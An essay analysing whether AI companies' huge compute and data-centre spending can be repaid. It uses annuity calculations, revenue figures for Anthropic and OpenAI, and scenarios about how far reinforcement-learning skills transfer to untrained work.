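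Anthropic has disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Most of the commitments are for compute and infrastructure, and the company's computing deals run from one to 20 years. The total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

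OpenAI's revenue figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and the loss and commitments in the table come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). The company has much further to go before its revenue covers its costs. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation in which the company expected to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and to use up $278 billion more cash than it brought in. It expected annual revenue to rise from about $36 billion to $350 billion over the same period, or 77% a year. The Radar Digital article reports that growth then stalled. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged since September, and sales were running nearly 20% below the company's expectations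 for the quarter.

### What each kind of spending is worth if RL proves narrow

Environments have the fewest other uses. A copy of Excel can train a model to use Excel, test later models and supply examples for mid-training. If RL proves narrow, laboratories will still want environments for all three purposes, and they will need more of them because each skill will need its own. The copy loses most of its value once models have mastered its tasks or can learn a new program on the job. But laboratories have little money at stake in environments compared with compute. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments over a year. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), so $1 billion would have paid for about 16 days of it.

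Compute is easier to redirect, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' requests or test a new learning method. A laboratory that gave up on RL could use its chips to serve more customers, if there were enough demand. This protects a single laboratory better than the industry, because if all the laboratories gave up on RL at once, their spare chips would push down the price of compute. A new method might also need different hardware. If Sutton's goal of a system that runs on 20 watts were achieved, data centres would have far less to do.

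Chips can be switched from one use to another, but a long contract fixes what a company spends on them. Anthropic has agreed to pay its partners $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases for its own planned data centres, and it will owe the rent whether or not it has a good use for the equipment.

If commercial RL proves narrow, research into other methods becomes more valuable, because someone will still have to discover how to make models learn new work efficiently. This research costs little compared with data centres, but if it fails, investors have nothing to resell.

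### The revenue that $100 billion of equipment needs

Equipment has to earn back its price and a return on the money tied up in it before it wears out or becomes obsolete. The annuity formula gives the amount it has to earn each year:

$$A = P \times \frac{r}{1 - (1+r)^{-n}}$$

Here $P$ is the price of the equipment, $n$ is its useful life in years and $r$ is the annual cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders require, taken here as 10%.

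Over five years, $100 billion of equipment has to earn about $26 billion a year. If half of revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, the owner needs about $53 billion a year in sales. Delays are expensive because the owner has fewer years to earn the money back and has to pay for the capital while waiting.

| Useful life | Needed each year after running costs | Revenue needed at a 50% margin |
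|---|---|---|
| Three years | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| Five years | $26 billion | $53 billion |
| Six years | $23 billion | $46 billion |
| Five years, with no revenue in the first | $35 billion | $69 billion |
| Five years, with no revenue in the first two | $49 billion | $97 billion |

Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40, according to Fitzgerald. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter. If the buildings last 20 years, this mix of spending requires only about $38 billion of revenue for every $100 billion spent. But a server that still works after six years may no longer be worth running if newer ones do the same work for much less.

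Assuming the equipment lasts five years, the roughly $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026 needs $385 billion of revenue a year. That is 3.6 times the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter rate. This comparison treats the whole chain from data centre to customer as one business. It overstates the shortfall, because the four companies also use the equipment for advertising, ordinary cloud services and their own AI products. Amazon spent $51 billion of its $79 billion in capital spending on its cloud division.

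However, 2026 is only one year of spending. If the companies spend $730 billion a year for five years, they will be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once and will need about $1.9 trillion in annual revenue. If they spend $1 trillion a year, they will need $2.6 trillion. The two laboratories' most hopeful figures are far lower. OpenAI projects revenue of $350 billion for 2030, and PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic would need $345–450 billion that year to justify a valuation of $965 billion.

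### If skills transfer strongly

If training on spreadsheets and code makes a model much better at work it has never practised, the model could do jobs too small to justify their own training, such as one firm's unusual monthly report. Training a skill directly costs about $3.4 million at the prices assumed earlier, so no laboratory would do it to save one firm $100,000 a year. If the model needed only ten examples, costing $34,000, the firm could recover the cost in about four months. Investors would gain most from these small jobs, because on popular skills the laboratory would save only on training, which already costs little compared with data centres.

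Revenue could also arrive sooner, since a firm would not have to wait for a laboratory to train the model on its kind of work. Chips would be a safer purchase because demand would come from the whole economy. If coding customers left, the same chips could serve accountants or lawyers.

But strong transfer would make a laboratory easier to imitate. A rival could get similar general skills by training on enough variety, without copying thousands of environments. Dwarkesh expects competition to stay fierce because poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering have so far wiped out every laboratory's lead. Customers would then get most of the benefit through lower prices. Price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

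Even a modest price war could sharply reduce an AI company's value. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was about 44% in the second quarter. It calculates that the company would be worth 70–81% less if that margin fell below 35%. With costs unchanged, a 14% price cut would lower the margin to 35%. A very capable model could therefore be a poor investment if three other companies sold one just as good.

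### If laboratories must train each skill

With task-by-task coverage, the market consists of the skills that laboratories have trained. An occupational task accounts for about $1 billion of American pay a year on average. If a laboratory could collect 5% of that by doing the task well, each task would bring in $50 million a year, far more than the $3.4 million it cost to train. Building environments would be an excellent business on these assumptions. Paying for the data centres would be harder:

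| Spending to repay | Revenue needed each year | Tasks needed at 5% of pay | Tasks needed at 20% of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion once | $53 billion | 1,060 | 260 |
| $730 billion once | $385 billion | 7,700 | 1,900 |
| $730 billion a year for five years | $1.9 trillion | 38,500 | 9,600 |
| $1 trillion a year for five years | $2.6 trillion | 52,800 | 13,200 |

Narrow success could repay the spending of 2026, especially in fields such as programming, where a laboratory might collect more than 5% of workers' pay. It could not repay five years of such spending from American customers at 5%, even if models did all 18,838 tasks on the American list, many of which are physical. Sales abroad would help. Dwarkesh has put all human wages at roughly $50 trillion a year, and 5% of that is $2.5 trillion, but to earn that much, models would have to do nearly all the paid work in the world, including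 physical work such as plumbing. At 5% of pay, only a system close to general capability, probably with robots, would earn enough to repay the five years of spending.

Training the skills would also take time. At 1,000 training tasks for each of 7,700 occupational tasks, a laboratory would need 7.7 million training tasks. Buying 50,000 a month would take almost 13 years, by which time the laboratory would have replaced its chips at least twice. At 20% of pay, it would need about three years. Laboratories have a head start because customers already pay for coding and office work, but they would have to choose the most valuable skills first, and several laboratories would have to share the work.

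If training on narrow tasks improves only those tasks, a laboratory would have some protection from rivals. A competitor would need its own legal tasks to match a model trained on exclusive ones, although it might get some of the skill through distillation or by hiring the same lawyers. But the trained skills could suddenly lose their value if another company developed a model that learned them on the job. The laboratory's chips would keep more of their value if the new method ran on them.

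### If AI automates research

A laboratory that is counting on automated research expects to be its own best customer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making this the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The market could eventually include every kind of work, but much of the money might arrive only after researchers find a better learning method and train a new model with it.

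Suppose a laboratory spends $100 billion on research computing and expects a result in three years. At a 10% cost of capital, the result has to be worth $133 billion by then. If the chance of success is one in five, it has to be worth $666 billion. If it takes five years, the figure rises to $805 billion. Only a discovery with very wide uses would be worth that much, so this investment, unlike buying chips to serve programmers, depends on general capability.

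A better learning method would make new fields cheap to enter, but it might also be easy to copy. Even if a laboratory keeps its code secret, rivals who learn that the method exists will know it is worth looking for. Dwarkesh expects other laboratories to replicate early progress on continual learning soon after its release, because using the product will reveal much about how it works.

The new method could make existing chips more valuable or leave some of them unused. If it runs on them, each chip can do more valuable work. But if it needs a tenth as many chips for the same work and customers don't want ten times as much work, some of the equipment will stand idle. Meta already faces this question. It describes its Muse model as very expensive to run and expects to improve the model's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. If competition then forced the price down tenfold as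 well, Meta would need customers to use the model ten times as much to keep its revenue the same.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

In December 2025, Dwarkesh used laboratories' revenue to argue that their models were far less capable than human workers. If models could do what people do, he reasoned, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions, and he put the laboratories' revenue four orders of magnitude lower, meaning 10,000 times smaller. The gap in orders of magnitude is

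$$\text{gap} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{W}{R}\right),$$

where $W$ is annual wages and $R$ is annual revenue. Multiplying quarterly revenue by four gives these gaps:

| Annual wages | Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| $30 trillion | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| $50 trillion | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

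Dwarkesh's figure was about right for Anthropic alone if wages were $50 trillion, but too large for the industry. The gap for Anthropic has since shrunk by 1.1 orders of magnitude, because its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. The gap for the two companies together is now between two and three orders of magnitude. Actual quarterly revenue is safer to use here than the annualised figures that companies announce. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

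A twelvefold rise in revenue does not show that Claude became twelve times as capable, or any more general, because a company can sell the same skill to more customers. Suppose the world's programmers earn $2 trillion a year and AI laboratories can collect 10% of that by helping them. Revenue from programming alone would be $200 billion, almost twice the current total revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the models might still be very bad at planning an experiment. Advertising would also raise revenue without any new skill, and OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February.

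Low revenue is also weaker evidence against general capability than Dwarkesh thinks. If models could do all of the knowledge work that now costs $30 trillion, but competition held their price to 1% of wages, AI labs would earn $300 billion, less than three times their current revenue. His inference is stronger if only a few companies sell such models and have enough chips to meet demand, because they could then charge much closer to a worker's wage.

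Dwarkesh himself expects models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work, so investors could do well even if he is right about general AI. Revenue by type of work would be a more useful test of generality than total revenue. Unlike more sales of coding tools, high revenue from small, firm-specific jobs for which nobody had built training tasks would be evidence of transfer or learning on the job.

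### Whether specialised RL services will outcompete general models

Some people expect that if transfer is weak, the profits will go to companies that offer reinforcement learning as a service. These companies would take an existing model, work with a customer's experts to build tasks and graders, and train the model until it did one job well. Supporters argue that this is a safer investment than general AI, because developers already know that a model usually learns a well-defined task with enough practice. A specialist model can also be smaller and cheaper to run. Private training data would be harder for a rival to steal than a few ideas about how to build a general learner.

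Specialised models can save a lot of money. Cursor's Composer, for example, costs about a tenth as much as competing coding models, according to its research lead. Suppose a general model costs $10 for each insurance claim it processes, a specialised model costs $1, and training the specialised model costs $3.4 million. The specialised model pays for itself after about 378,000 claims. If the general model's price then falls to $2, the saving drops to $1 a claim, and it takes 3.4 million claims to recover the training cost. A specialised service is therefore a good business for large, stable jobs, but it is risky where general models are quickly getting cheaper.

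Critics reply that a general laboratory can buy the same data and add the skill to its own model, which would then process claims equally well and do other work too. Liu, Guan and colleagues found that narrow training can damage other skills, but laboratories can limit this, for example by training separate expert models and merging them. Large laboratories can also afford to buy the specialist companies. A hospital's records or a bank's trading history would be harder for them to get, so the service has the best chance where the customer owns valuable data and refuses to share it.

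Many problems also require knowledge from more than one specialist model. A model trained on invoices may flag a supplier's charge as too high, while a model trained on contracts could identify the March price increase that explains it. Unless someone connects the two, the company disputes a correct invoice. People working together on a project avoid such mistakes because they share a lot of background knowledge. Setting up and supervising dozens of specialist models could cost more than they save on computing.

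### Buying compute a year too early

In his 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei guessed that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy as much compute as it could. Amodei answered that he was less sure when customers would pay for such a system than when it would exist. The revenue might follow in one or two years, or possibly five, and a company has to order data centres a year or two before it can use them.

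He worked through an example. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match and revenue reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if revenue reached $1 trillion later than forecast.

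Anthropic's revenue has since kept up with the faster rate. Tenfold growth would have brought annualized revenue to about $42 billion by mid-August, and third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. But growth of 47% a quarter is a little under fivefold a year, so an order based on another tenfold increase would now look dangerous.

Amodei also gave a simplified model of profit in which a laboratory pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half to serve customers and half for research, and earns $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customer demand halves, revenue falls to $75 billion and the laboratory loses $25 billion, but it has $75 billion of compute for research. The value of the extra research depends on how well AI can do it. Patel argued that a laboratory with a "country of geniuses" could use them to improve AI even if no outside customer wanted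 them. Amodei replied that each extra dollar of research compute brings less benefit, and that a company that runs out of money cannot use the discoveries.

The same economic model can explain why a laboratory loses money while its products are profitable. Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a total profit of $2 billion. If the laboratory spends $10 billion that same year on training the next model, it loses $7 billion for the year. Amodei expects profits to appear once training costs stop growing so fast, since competition among only a few companies need not push prices down to cost. That argument is weaker if open models or well-funded newcomers can catch up.

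Anthropic's commitments look manageable if growth continues at a fraction of its recent rate. Spread evenly over seven years, $895 billion would come to $128 billion a year. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, and at that ratio it would need revenue of about $265 billion a year. If revenue grew by 50% a year from the third quarter's level, it would reach that amount around the end of 2029. Payments will not be even, though, and weak sales in a year when several large contracts begin could still cause trouble.

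In December 2025, Dwarkesh expected general AI within the next decade or two, later than Amodei expects it. If it takes even ten years, companies will have scrapped the chips they bought in 2026 by then, so revenue from AI with narrower skills has to cover the cost of those chips. If Amodei is right, the same chips could still be running when general AI arrives.

### Paying for other methods

A few laboratories are looking for methods that would not need task-by-task training. Richard Sutton left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to start Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". He wants fundamentally new ideas instead of further adjustments to them. Such work needs researchers and time more than it needs giant data centres, at least in its early stages.

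Investors could fund a lot of research into better learning methods for a small fraction of what companies spend on equipment. Giving $500 million to each of 20 laboratories, for example, would cost $10 billion, less than 5% of what the four large companies spent in the third quarter. If each laboratory had an independent 2% chance of finding a much better method, there would be a 33% chance that at least one succeeded. At a 10% annual cost of capital, the investors would break even if a success were worth about $49 billion to them after five years.

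The real odds could be much worse. If the laboratories share a mistaken idea, they will tend to fail together. Investors may also capture little of a discovery's value if larger companies copy it within months. If investors captured a tenth, the discovery would have to be worth about $490 billion in total. A method that let models learn ordinary jobs from a few examples could easily be worth more than that, and some of the companies' computing commitments are still larger than $490 billion.

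This funding would also insure against a failure of commercial RL. If RL produces general capability by itself, the other methods will be less useful, but the investor's chips will be in heavy use. If RL stays narrow, a better method will be worth more. An investor who owns data centres has a further reason to buy a share in Oak Lab, because Oak Lab's success could make those data centres much less valuable.

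### Whether the spending is excessive

People who think companies are spending too much can point to how little cash is left. Fitzgerald calculates that the four large companies had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past year, a measure called free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet alone has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion from investors but now hopes for $20 billion at most, and according to Radar Digital it is still having trouble completing the deal.

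Some of the demand for compute also depends on money from the companies that supply it. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, both of which supply OpenAI with computing. Anthropic's suppliers have also invested in the company, and Broadcom could provide another $42 billion of financing. If Amazon invests a dollar in a laboratory that spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's sales rise by a dollar before any outside customer has paid for AI. Supplier financing is common in other industries and can be sensible, but it means that a fall in demand would reduce both the suppliers' sales and the value of their investments.

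The best evidence in favor of the spending is that customers want more computing power than the companies can provide. Anthropic pays a premium for short-term compute, which it would not do if it had chips to spare. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries, not weak demand. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Investors also put $93.5 billion into Anthropic's share offering after they had seen its accounts.

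A shortage in 2026 is good evidence that the chips in use now will pay for themselves, even if the models running on them remain narrow. It is much weaker evidence about chips arriving in 2029, when laboratories may have covered the most profitable skills and competitors may have driven down prices. Spending a trillion dollars a year until then makes sense only if AI companies can collect a large share of the wages in many occupations, or if models become general enough to do work they weren't trained for. A company that can wait for its 2027 sales before ordering equipment for 2029 takes much less risk than one that has already signed the contracts.
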